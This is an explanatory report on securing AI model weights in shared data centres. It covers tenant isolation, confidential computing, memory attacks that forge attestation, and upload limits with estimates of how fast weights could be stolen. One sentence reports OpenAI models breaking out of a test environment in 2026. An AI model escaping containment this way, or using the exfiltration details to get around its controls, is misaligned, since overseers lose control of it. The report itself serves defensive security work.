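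Two cooperating programs could also use the counters to pass about 8,500 bits a second between partitions. At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 30 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take a fraction of a second. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it did not consider them a security issue, because the leak was coarse and tenants who distrust each other do not share the NVLink connection. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack does not need a shared connection. NVIDIA's argument that the leak is coarse is reasonable for most customers, but weaker for a lab that wants to hide which model it is running.

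Giving each tenant a whole GPU does not prevent every leak. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) shows that two GPUs in the same computer still compete for its main memory, and that a tenant using one can measure the delays caused by the tenant using the other. Putting tenants on separate computers would remove this channel but leave more hardware idle.

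### The network between machines

A cluster normally has one network for traffic with the outside world and a much faster one that connects the accelerators. The fast network should let a tenant's machines exchange data only with each other. On InfiniBand, a common type of fast network, operators use partition keys to control which machines can communicate. Other keys protect the network's settings.

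During training, thousands of accelerators on this network work on one step, exchange results, and cannot start the next step until the slowest has finished, so a small delay on one link holds up all of them. To save time, a machine can write directly into another's memory without involving the receiving machine's operating system. This also bypasses the software that would normally inspect the traffic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that the places where an operator could inspect traffic and enforce rules "simply don't exist" in these networks.

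The keys can also be misconfigured. On one cluster, Nanos and colleagues found that the provider had given them a private partition but left the default one active, and a standard diagnostic tool listed 532 machines and other endpoints, some belonging to other customers. On another cluster, their four machines could not reach each other but could see 80 machines on the network. A provider's marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or soften a published sentence about visible endpoints, saying it could hurt the brand, but SemiAnalysis kept it.

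Correct keys would have prevented both errors, and automatic checks could catch them. Adding the missing inspection points is harder, because any delay they add would recur at every step of training. The software that runs the network needs protection as well. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager, which controls InfiniBand networks, among the products with newly announced flaws.

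### Storage and dashboards

A tenant should be able to open only its own files and should not be able to reach the network that serves other tenants' storage. Shared storage is attractive for training because thousands of machines have to read the same data at high speed and frequently save copies of the model. In the SemiAnalysis tests, some storage servers did not enforce access rights properly. Others were on an underlying network that tenants could reach directly, bypassing the virtual network meant to separate them from each other.

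Monitoring systems can expose customers' data to one another even when the storage keeps it separate. One provider gave each customer a dashboard that displayed only the performance of that customer's machines, but the access key behind it could retrieve everyone's figures. The testers could see project names, how busy each GPU was, and how many requests customers' models were answering. This information would help an attacker choose a target, though it doesn't include model weights.

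### Controllers and firmware

Every server also contains a small second computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets technicians restart and repair the machine remotely. It works even when the main operating system is off, and it can change how the server starts up and replace its firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. Malicious firmware can survive a full disk wipe. Tenants should therefore be unable to reach the BMCs or the management network that connects them, but Nanos and colleagues found some of these networks open.

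Newer clusters add another computer in the network card. NVIDIA's BlueField cards have their own processor, memory and operating system, and many providers use them to enforce the barriers between tenants. By default, the cards trust the administrator of the server they sit in. That makes sense in a company's own data centre, but a customer who rents a whole server is usually its administrator. In an early check of a handful of providers, the testers found at least one server from which a tenant could reach the card's management side. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that blocks this access.

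When a customer leaves, the provider normally reinstalls the server's operating system but not the firmware on the network card or in the BMC, so a tenant's tampering there could remain when the next tenant arrives. Providers can rewrite all of this firmware between customers, though the machine earns nothing while they do. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the code it is running, could confirm the result, but only for components that support it. Outsiders can't easily check the rest because, as IAPS notes, AI hardware designs are mostly secret and several vendors share responsibility for defending the hardware.

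### Which risks come first

In a 2026 report, Lava Labs ranked these weaknesses in a list it calls "Forge". The table is based on the account in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*.

| Rank | Risk | Why AI makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tampering with firmware or hardware | Dense GPU clusters need complex firmware |
| 2 | Weaknesses in networks and chip connections | Fast networks are often unencrypted and poorly monitored |
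| 3 | Poor isolation of tenants and unsafe reuse of machines | Unrelated customers use the same GPUs in turn |
| 4 | Insecure management networks | Operators rely heavily on powerful remote controls |
| 5 | Compromised suppliers | GPU shortages push builders towards less suitable chips |
| 6 | Insecure building systems, such as cooling | Dense clusters tolerate heat badly |
| 7 | Careless handling of data and models | The workloads are unusually valuable |
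| 8 | Gaps in certification and openness | Customers depend on providers they cannot inspect |
| 9 | Insecure operational services | These services concentrate privileges |
| 10 | Slow patching and late warning of flaws | There is more firmware to keep up to date |

Lava Labs lists the risks mainly in order of severity. It puts five of them first because they lie below the operating system, are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster. It considers slow patching the easiest risk to detect and fix, and the least likely to cause a catastrophe for tenants.

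The SemiAnalysis tests suggest that slow patching should rank higher than last. Outdated software helped the testers run code in another tenant's environment, and it left the Wiz flaw usable for a year after NVIDIA fixed it. Tampered firmware may well do more damage once it is in place, but an attacker who can use a published flaw has little need for it. A provider with limited time should probably start with patches and network keys, which take little effort, while a lab that expects a state to attack it has to take the threats at the top of the list just as seriously.

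### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the lab combined several of these layers in the clusters it then used to develop models. The clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud under Kubernetes. Kubernetes rules limited what each job could do, and some riskier jobs ran in gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a container and the host. The network blocked all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. Storage for model weights used private links, which reduced its exposure to the internet.

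A researcher who wanted access to that storage needed approval from more than one person, and the permission expired after a set time. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest role that would give the researcher enough access, and people checked its suggestions. Changes to the infrastructure's code also needed several approvals. An outside security firm and OpenAI's own red team had tested the environment. The company did not publish the results and deliberately withheld how it detected intruders.

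OpenAI also said that research sometimes required exceptions to the rules, with other safeguards to compensate. Even without exceptions, a list of approved destinations only stops a program from contacting unknown servers, and an attacker may be able to misuse a server on the list. The 2024 design is no longer current, since OpenAI tightened its isolation after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

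### What an "air gap" leaves open

Even if a cluster is cut off to prevent all these leaks, someone still has to manage the machines, which was OpenAI's earlier objection. If the cluster runs a model that serves customers, requests must also come in and answers must go out. Guo and Tomlinson's design handles this traffic with a gateway that checks each request, passes it to a server and records the exchange. A network with such a gateway can be very restricted, but it is still connected to the outside.

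An operator who promises an "air gap" has to say which connections are missing, because the term can describe several arrangements. The storage might have no route to the internet while the servers that answer requests do. Data might be able to enter but not leave. Staff might carry in updates on a disk, which gives an attacker a way in. Cutting the outside connection also doesn't separate the jobs inside, so two tenants in an isolated building could still spy on each other through a shared GPU.

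Some work can run truly offline, but with less flexibility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites for running finished models under very tight security, which RAND says can be built with proven technology. The sites have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these limits make them unsuitable for general use and recommends them for national security, emergencies and pilot projects.

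Idle hardware could be one of the largest costs of an isolated cluster. If a lab needed the cluster only 30% of the time, it would stand idle for the other 70%, when a shared cluster could run other jobs. Each useful hour would then cost more than three times as much as on a fully used shared cluster. Staff would also have to check every software update and bring it in.

Training would be harder still to take offline. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so engineers who now log in from elsewhere would have to work on site. A training run that spans several data centres depends on long-distance links, so it would have to fit into a single data centre. Jobs with few inputs and a small result, such as testing whether an unreleased model can help build a weapon, would be least affected. An agent that has to search the web or work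 in a customer's systems could not do its job offline.

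## Can model weights stay encrypted while the model runs?

Model weights can stay encrypted almost everywhere except in the chip that is using them, because the chip normally needs the unencrypted numbers to do arithmetic. Homomorphic encryption would let the chip compute on the weights without decrypting them, but it is still too immature for AI inference at scale, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

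Confidential computing is the practical alternative. It decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even someone who controls the operating system should not be able to read the TEE's memory. If this works, a cloud company's staff can run a lab's model without being able to copy it, and a hacker who takes over their accounts cannot copy it either.

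### From power-on to decrypted weights

The weights start out encrypted in storage, and a separate key management system holds the key.

1. Identity. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. No software, firmware or host computer ever has access to it, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Intel and AMD processors sign with keys of their own.
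2. Measured start-up. The hardware computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. In the systems that *C8s* (2026) covers, the fingerprint includes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the programs on top, and the processor computes it before the operating system starts.
3. Attestation. The chips sign these measurements in a report. A verifier, such as NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of known good values.
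4. Key release. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in its report. If the report passes, the key management system uses that public key to encrypt the key to the weights, so only that TEE can open it.
5. Decryption. The TEE decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted link.
6. Encrypted replies. A customer's software can check a report too, then encrypt its prompt so that only the TEE can read it. The reply comes back the same way.

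NVIDIA says that attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow down individual requests.

A valid report identifies the program in the TEE, but that program could still leak the weights, through a bug or on purpose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the lab, the cloud company and ideally the customers to be able to read its source code. Those parties also need to know that the running program matches that code. One way to check this is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and confirms that the results are identical.

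The lab also has to decide where to keep the key. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient place, because it may already be able to check attestation reports. But a hacker who takes over the lab's administrator account could change the service's rules and decrypt the weights. A key system on the lab's own machines avoids this, though the lab has to build it securely and connect it to the cloud over an outside network.

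The third option is to run the key system inside a TEE, so the key never leaves protected hardware. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, but it is difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key system offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights.

### One request through eight GPUs

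Suppose a lab rents a server with eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and splits a model across them. The server has passed attestation and loaded the weights, and a customer sends a prompt.

| Stage | State of the data | Whom the lab and customer have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt travels to the server | Encrypted | The chip makers, whose keys sign the report |
| The host processor prepares the prompt | Encrypted in main memory, readable inside the processor | Intel or AMD, and whoever checked the program |
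| The processor sends data and commands to the GPUs | Encrypted | NVIDIA's driver and firmware |
| The GPUs run the model | Weights and prompt readable in the chip, and probably in its memory | NVIDIA, and anyone who can physically reach the GPU |
| The GPUs exchange partial results | Encrypted on Blackwell, readable on the older Hopper generation | NVIDIA, and on Hopper anyone who can tap the links |
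| The reply returns to the customer | Encrypted | Whoever checked that the program keeps no copy |

The GPUs repeat their exchange many times for every token of the reply.

The table uses "probably" because published descriptions of GPU memory conflict. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and *C8s* state that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) and *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) state that the weights are unencrypted there and that access controls keep other software out.

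The second account is more convincing. Jain and colleagues explain that the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, so decrypting them each time would be far too slow. Asad and Grunseid studied speed and assumed the security guarantee held.

### How much slower is it?

NVIDIA and two smaller companies have measured how much confidential computing slows AI models on recent hardware. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs AI models for customers inside TEEs. In the table, "tuned" means software adapted to confidential computing.

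| Source | GPUs | Work | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Inference, tuned software | 1–7.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | Inference, tuned software | About 1.5% lower throughput on four, 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference, standard software | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Inference, standard software | From 30% to over 100% longer between tokens |
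| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 11–24% longer per step |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s or H200s | Fine-tuning | 18–32% lower throughput |

NVIDIA claims 98% of normal performance in its headline, but only two of the 14 settings in its results reached that figure. The average loss across all 14 was about 4%, which is still small.

Most of the difference between 1% and 100% comes from software. In confidential mode, the GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed, but delays occur when data or commands pass between it and the host processor. The GPU normally reads the host's memory directly, but it can't read the TEE's memory, so everything has to go through a shared staging area in encrypted form.

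Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. vLLM, a popular inference program, sends roughly 185 commands to produce each new token, so the added delay comes to about 2.2 milliseconds per token. In their test, confidential computing increased the time for each step from 4.51 milliseconds to 6.79, a difference of 2.28.

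Programmers can remove most of this overhead by recording a long series of commands once and having the GPU replay it with a single command. The GPU also has to send each finished token back to the host. In confidential mode, the program that schedules the work can get stuck waiting for this tiny transfer, leaving the GPU idle. Moving the wait to a separate thread lets the scheduler continue. With both changes, the performance loss on one GPU fell below 1% in most of Asad and Grunseid's tests.

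When a model runs on several GPUs, some of the delay is harder to remove. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to encryption on NVLink, the connection between the GPUs, and describe it as a minimum set by the hardware. Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay on Hopper GPUs, which do not encrypt NVLink, and suspect the GPU's secure firmware instead. If they are right, NVIDIA might be able to reduce the delay with an update.

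The loss also depends on the length of the reply. On eight B200s, it was about 14% for replies of 256 tokens but about 1% for replies of 2,048, because most of the encrypted traffic occurs while the GPUs process the prompt. NVIDIA and Tinfoil both have a commercial interest in reporting a low loss, but Tinfoil published the highest figures.

### Protecting a whole rack

On Blackwell servers of this kind, the protected area covers at most eight GPUs. A model that needs more than eight has to send data between servers. Network cards usually read GPU memory directly, but confidential computing blocks this, so the data has to pass through both host processors and their encrypted staging areas. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect, but they expect it to complicate systems that process prompts on some servers and generate replies on others.

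NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 processors, encrypts every connection among them, according to VentureBeat. A model that needs 30 GPUs would take four Blackwell servers but would fit inside one protected rack, so its traffic would avoid the slow route between servers. The GPUs would still have to encrypt their commands and exchanges. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "performance comparable to unencrypted models" for this generation, but all the measurements above come from earlier chips.

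A rack is large enough to serve many models but tiny compared with a training cluster. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks. Jain and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's encryption does not cover the networks between racks. A lab could encrypt that traffic itself, but this would slow the run further.

A hardware standard called TDISP could eventually remove the staging area by letting GPUs and network cards exchange encrypted data directly with a TEE. The chips, drivers and operating systems all have to support it first.

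### Why a cluster is harder than a chip

A lab with thousands of machines has to check thousands of reports before it releases any keys. *C8s* describes a version of Kubernetes in which one service checks each machine's processor and GPU evidence together.

Checking them together matters because an attacker might combine a genuine report from one chip with a compromised machine elsewhere. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, list this among the unsolved problems of attestation. The problem is larger in a Vera Rubin rack, where the verifier has to establish that dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches belong to the same trusted system.

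Every firmware update changes the measurements, so the lab has to approve the new values before an updated machine can get its key. The lab also has to withdraw approval from the old version. Otherwise an attacker could start software with a known flaw, obtain a genuine report for it and receive the key. If a cluster updates its machines in stages, the lab has to keep both versions approved during the update, which leaves the old flaw usable until the last machine is done.

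Labs often use chips from several makers. When a model runs across many machines, a single machine without confidential computing is enough to break the model's protection, according to Jain and colleagues. Even when every chip supports confidential computing, the lab has to handle different kinds of attestation report.

*EnclaveX* (2026) uses the industry's common outline for attestation, in which one party makes claims about its hardware and software and another decides whether to trust them. There is less agreement on the details. Nertney and Gilson report inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy, which sets out the reports a verifier should accept. VentureBeat reported that in a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC, 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation. Until suppliers agree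 on more of the details, a lab that switches between them may have to rebuild part of its system for checking attestation.

### Monitoring a machine nobody can look into

Confidential computing blocks many of the tools that engineers use to find faults. NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling in this mode because the measurements could reveal protected data. Engineers can still measure total throughput and activity on the host. That may be enough for a stable inference service, but without detailed profiling it is harder to find the one slow GPU holding up a training run.

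Encrypted prompts could also make it harder for a lab to detect misuse. A lab that looks for dangerous requests, or for the mass querying used in distillation, has to see at least some of what its customers send. It could run an automatic filter inside the TEE and tell customers what the filter reports.

A lab can also protect its weights without hiding customers' prompts from itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting weights and hiding prompts as independent goals, and describe systems that pursue either or both. A lab worried mainly about theft of its weights can therefore still monitor prompts for misuse, though its customers get less privacy.

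### What labs and outsiders have produced together

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which Anthropic worked on with Pattern Labs (now Irregular), gives weight security as one of two main reasons for adopting the technology. It contains a reference design and a long list of ways it could fail, from badly set access rules to a compromised computer that builds the TEE's software. The paper is a useful checklist, but it reports no working system or test results. It also leaves out training, backups and the links between accelerators, which are some of the hardest parts for a frontier lab.

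Work on software has produced clearer results. NVIDIA and the developers of SGLang, an open-source inference program, have changed SGLang so that it runs efficiently in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid tested similar changes and found that most of the 34–39% loss disappeared. Tinfoil has measured the slowdown with several partners, including Meta, with which it measured inference on Llama models.

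Cloud companies have used outside auditors too. Amazon says that its Nitro system gives its own operators no access to customers' data, and it has put that promise in its terms of service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that customers can hardly check such a promise themselves. In 2023 the security firm NCC Group published a review of Amazon's claims.

NVIDIA says that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, will also use NVIDIA's confidential computing on Google Cloud. Cohere's *Security Model* describes how the AI company's service hides prompts and replies from the infrastructure's operator. Both companies emphasise users' privacy.

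NVIDIA's "Confidential Bare Metal" is aimed more directly at labs that want to protect models on rented machines. At least 11 cloud companies, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. This shows that supply is growing, but it is little evidence of how many frontier models already run this way. Jain and colleagues write that most inference still runs without confidential computing. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a chance of about 70% that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

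### Attacks on the memory hardware

In 2025, academic researchers broke the protection of several processors by attaching a device to the memory. The first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked against SGX, an older Intel TEE technology, on servers with DDR4 memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that WireTap recorded encrypted data on its way to memory and built a dictionary that matched it to the original data. This was possible because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data can produce the same encrypted result repeatedly.

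In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extended the method to newer DDR5 servers. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, used equipment that cost less than $1,000. It extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's current TEE technologies, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a dishonest operator would already have.

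An attacker with an attestation key can sign false reports. The group forged a report for Intel's technology with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The group also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI work on a GPU with no TEE protection. The key came from the processor, so the group defeated the GPU's security without breaking into the GPU.

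Intel replied that physical attacks of this kind were already outside the scope of its protections. According to the forum post, AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates. The post adds that Intel cannot fix its memory encryption with a software update.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, are meant to handle. The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a company that mainly fears remote hackers and trusts its cloud provider's physical security, but it poorly suits a lab that uses confidential computing so that it does not have to trust the provider.

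RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, it asks for a TEE with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their processors do not protect against a device on the memory connection. A lab would need something else to meet RAND's condition, such as strict control of the building or the purpose-built weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose.

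### What is still protected

Confidential computing is still worth using against attackers who have no physical access to the hardware. A hacker who takes over the host, or another customer who escapes from a virtual machine, should find only encrypted memory. These are common routes into a shared cluster, and the protection adds only a few per cent of overhead to inference.

This protection has had flaws. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated part of AMD's protection using only software, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data. In February 2025, Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check their own low-level code that could let an attacker load a malicious version. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with updates, if operators install them.

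The protection is much weaker against someone with physical access. An attacker might even be able to buy a machine, extract a key from it, and use that key to vouch for an unprotected machine in a data centre. A lab can guard against this by releasing the keys that decrypt its weights only to machines on its own list. Its security then depends partly on trusting the cloud company to keep that list accurate and guard the machines.

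The weights in a GPU's memory are harder to reach than those in a server's main memory. The 2025 attacks placed a device between a memory module and its slot. A large AI accelerator's high-bandwidth memory has no slot because it sits in the same package as the GPU. But an attacker who managed to probe that memory would probably find the weights unencrypted.

Confidential computing also doesn't protect copies outside the TEE, such as an unencrypted backup or a file on a researcher's laptop. A bug in the approved program could leak the weights, so a lab still needs limits on outgoing data. A thief who copies the encrypted file can keep it and hope to get the key later.

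### Scrambling the weights instead

CloakLM, a software system by Jain and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, leaves the weights unencrypted but scatters them around GPU memory. It is designed for a lab that trusts its own server but fears an attacker who can copy raw data from the GPU's memory or from its connection to the host. Inference software normally stores each layer in large continuous blocks and in a predictable order, which makes copied weights fairly easy to reassemble.

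CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and spreads each one over separate two-megabyte pages of memory. It can reshuffle the pages while the model runs. It also fills the connection to the host with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data through it. The inference program keeps a map of the pages, so it can use the model normally.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without CloakLM, they reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with it they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in the same time. The extra traffic also increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

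The overhead was low. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and an occasional reshuffle had no measurable effect on the speed of replies. This is an advantage over confidential computing on older or unsuitable hardware, but a smaller one on recent GPUs, where tuned software has brought confidential computing's performance loss well below the 10–20% that Jain and colleagues cite.

The results are weaker evidence of security than they may seem. The attack on GPU memory tried different orderings of the memory pages until the model worked. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways (32!), too many to try. A better attack might use patterns in the stored numbers to work out which pages belong together, but Jain and colleagues did not test an attack designed to defeat their system. They also emulated the attack on the connection to the host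 instead of using real snooping hardware, and tested it on a small image-type network that made yes-or-no classifications.

CloakLM is meant to make reassembling a stolen model cost more than training an equivalent one. Eight hours of failed attempts cannot establish that for a frontier model, because a thief might have months and a state's resources. CloakLM also does not protect the model if the attacker controls the host's operating system, because the attacker can then get the map of the pages. It could be a useful extra layer against someone who copies raw memory, but a lab that does not trust its host still needs a TEE.

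## Can a data centre stop stolen weights from leaving?

An attacker who has reached unencrypted weights still has to get them out of the data centre. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes using the size of the weights as a defence. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a typical text answer takes up a few kilobytes. If a lab caps the total data that can leave its inference servers, even an attacker who fully controls those servers can't send more than the cap allows. Theft is still possible, but the cap can give the lab time to notice it.

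A simple formula gives the time a theft would take:

T = S / (c × f × B)

S is the size of the weights and B is the rate at which data may leave. The thief can use a share f of that traffic and shrink the weights by a factor c before sending them.

If a model is one terabyte and outgoing traffic is limited to one megabyte a second, a thief who can use all the traffic needs a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to steal it. With only 1% of the traffic, the theft takes about 1,157 days, or more than three years. If the thief also compresses the weights 16-fold, it takes about 72 days. The table starts from that last case and changes one term at a time.

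| Change | Time to steal the model |
|---|---|
| None (1 TB, 1 MB a second, 1% usable, 16-fold compression) | 72 days |
| The model is 3.6 TB | 260 days |
| The thief cannot compress the weights | 1,157 days |
| The thief can use 0.1% of the traffic | 723 days |
| The thief can use all of the traffic | 17 hours |
| The limit is 1 TB a day | 6 days |

Doubling S doubles the time, and doubling any of the other terms halves it, so the terms that vary most in practice matter most. Frontier models probably differ in size by a factor of ten or so, and compression might let a thief send 4 to 30 times less data. The share of traffic a thief can use ranges from all of it to less than a thousandth, depending on how well the lab checks what it sends. The rate depends on the product, since video takes tens of thousands of times more data than text.

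### How low can the limit go?

A lab can't set the limit on outgoing data below what its customers need. According to a reply under Greenblatt's post, the method only makes sense if a lab's normal outflow is roughly the same size as its weights. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte. A limit alone would then delay a thief by about a day. A reader of the post suggested 1 to 10 terabytes for both figures, counting the text from one data centre. Both sets of figures are rough guesses, but they give a similar ratio of daily text to model size.

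Another reader pointed out that someone would notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. But a thief could avoid disturbing customers by using the headroom that a limit needs for busy periods. If the limit is twice the average traffic, half of it is unused on average.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave its systems, in *Activating ASL3 protections*. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that an attacker would struggle to remove the weights before being caught, but it gave no figure for the rate. It says that setting up the limits also helped it detect and respond to intruders, because it had to work out how data leaves its internal systems.

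Anthropic's May 2025 measures were meant mainly to stop non-state attackers, and the company said it might change them as it learned more. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that about a year later, Anthropic still enforced its limit on outbound data in the network rather than in hardware. An attacker who takes over the equipment that enforces a software limit can raise that limit. OpenAI's 2024 list of approved destinations restricted where data could go but not how much could be sent.

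A lab could lower its limit on outgoing data by compressing customers' answers before they leave and unpacking them outside the secure area. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested several ways to do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). Compression gives short codes to likely text, and language models are good at predicting text. An ordinary open model reduced chatbot answers to 18% of their original size without losing any text. Small add-ons trained on particular subjects brought this down to about 10%, even when the system had to choose the add-on from the prompt alone. A limit ten times lower makes a theft take ten times longer, which offsets most of what a thief gains by compressing the weights 16-fold.

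Stronger compression changes whether a data centre can stop stolen weights from leaving. On maths and coding problems, asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible, then compressing the result, reduced the answer to about 3% of its original size. In the most extreme version, a small model outside the secure area drafts an answer and improves it using the large model's replies to ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the secure area.

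The ten-bit method corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers that the small model got wrong and the large one got right, depending on the benchmark. The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and the small model corrected 67% of the same set by answering its own questions. On AIME, a harder maths test, the small model did better without the large model's help. The ten bits therefore carried less of the large model's knowledge than the headline suggests. According to the LessWrong post, the method isn't ready for production. Lossless compression is much closer to practical use, though it takes extra computing power.

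### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Labs already compress models, often two- to fourfold, to make them cheaper to run. A compressed model normally has to run fast and work right away. But a thief can accept a copy that works badly at first and repair it later with more training.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much further this allows compression to go. Their method replaces small groups of weights with the closest match from a shared list, then stores a rough correction for the error. Afterwards they trained the restored model on ordinary text. Brown and Mazeika had already reported 16-fold compression in an earlier workshop paper, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*

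The best result was for Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model that normally uses 16 bits for each weight. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. A leading conventional method scored 23.5% at the same size, about the same as guessing. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same extra training, so the training recovered knowledge still in the compressed model rather than adding it.

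The larger Qwen2-7B did worse, with its score dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per weight, roughly 10-fold compression. But it had much less repair training, 50 million tokens compared with a billion, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress.

The paper also suggests that Llama-3-70B might still work after 160-fold compression. That figure is based on the average error in the weights, and the team did not run the compressed model to check. The 16-fold result has much better support, although it comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than a frontier model.

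### What this does to the time

Brown and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to steal a model of about GPT-4's reported size, with 1.8 trillion weights filling 3.6 terabytes. They assume the attacker has already broken into the server and can read the weights, but has no physical access. The lab inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the data inside ordinary answers to fake customer accounts. They allow for up to 200,000 such accounts and assume that at most a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data.

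The table applies the formula to the top of those ranges. The last column uses the paper's assumption of 32-fold compression, which is slightly more than the amount that lowered Qwen2-1.5B's MMLU score by eight points.

| What an average user receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
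| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding one image a day to the output helps a thief more than compressing the weights 32-fold. A lab can avoid much of this added risk by running the language model on servers that send out only text, and generating images, voice and video on separate machines. The lab can then limit the language model's outgoing link to the amount of data that text needs, however much video customers receive.

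Slowing a theft only helps if someone is likely to notice it. Brown and colleagues give the chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days the theft takes. They set p at 0.1%, which with text only gives the uncompressed theft about a 0.2% chance of succeeding and the compressed one about 83%. If the lab raised p tenfold, to 1%, the compressed theft's chance would fall to about 15%.

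A 0.1% daily chance of detection means the average intrusion lasts nearly three years, which fits what national security experts told RAND about advanced attacks. But the model treats this chance as fixed, although a thief might be easier to spot when sending more data or running a large compression job on the lab's own servers. The results are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how long a real theft would take.

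### Defences built into the weights

The same study tested three ways to change the weights themselves. The team trained a model so that its weights were less regular and therefore harder to compress. This would lengthen a 72-day theft by only 3–10%, to at most 79 days.

A second defence, which Shlegeris proposed in 2023, keeps changing the weights without changing what the model does. Part of a language model depends only on the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The lab can multiply one by a third matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse, leaving the product the same. Pieces that a thief copies on different days then no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that standard algebra can undo much of the scrambling. They recovered a useful version of one layer with little compute, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

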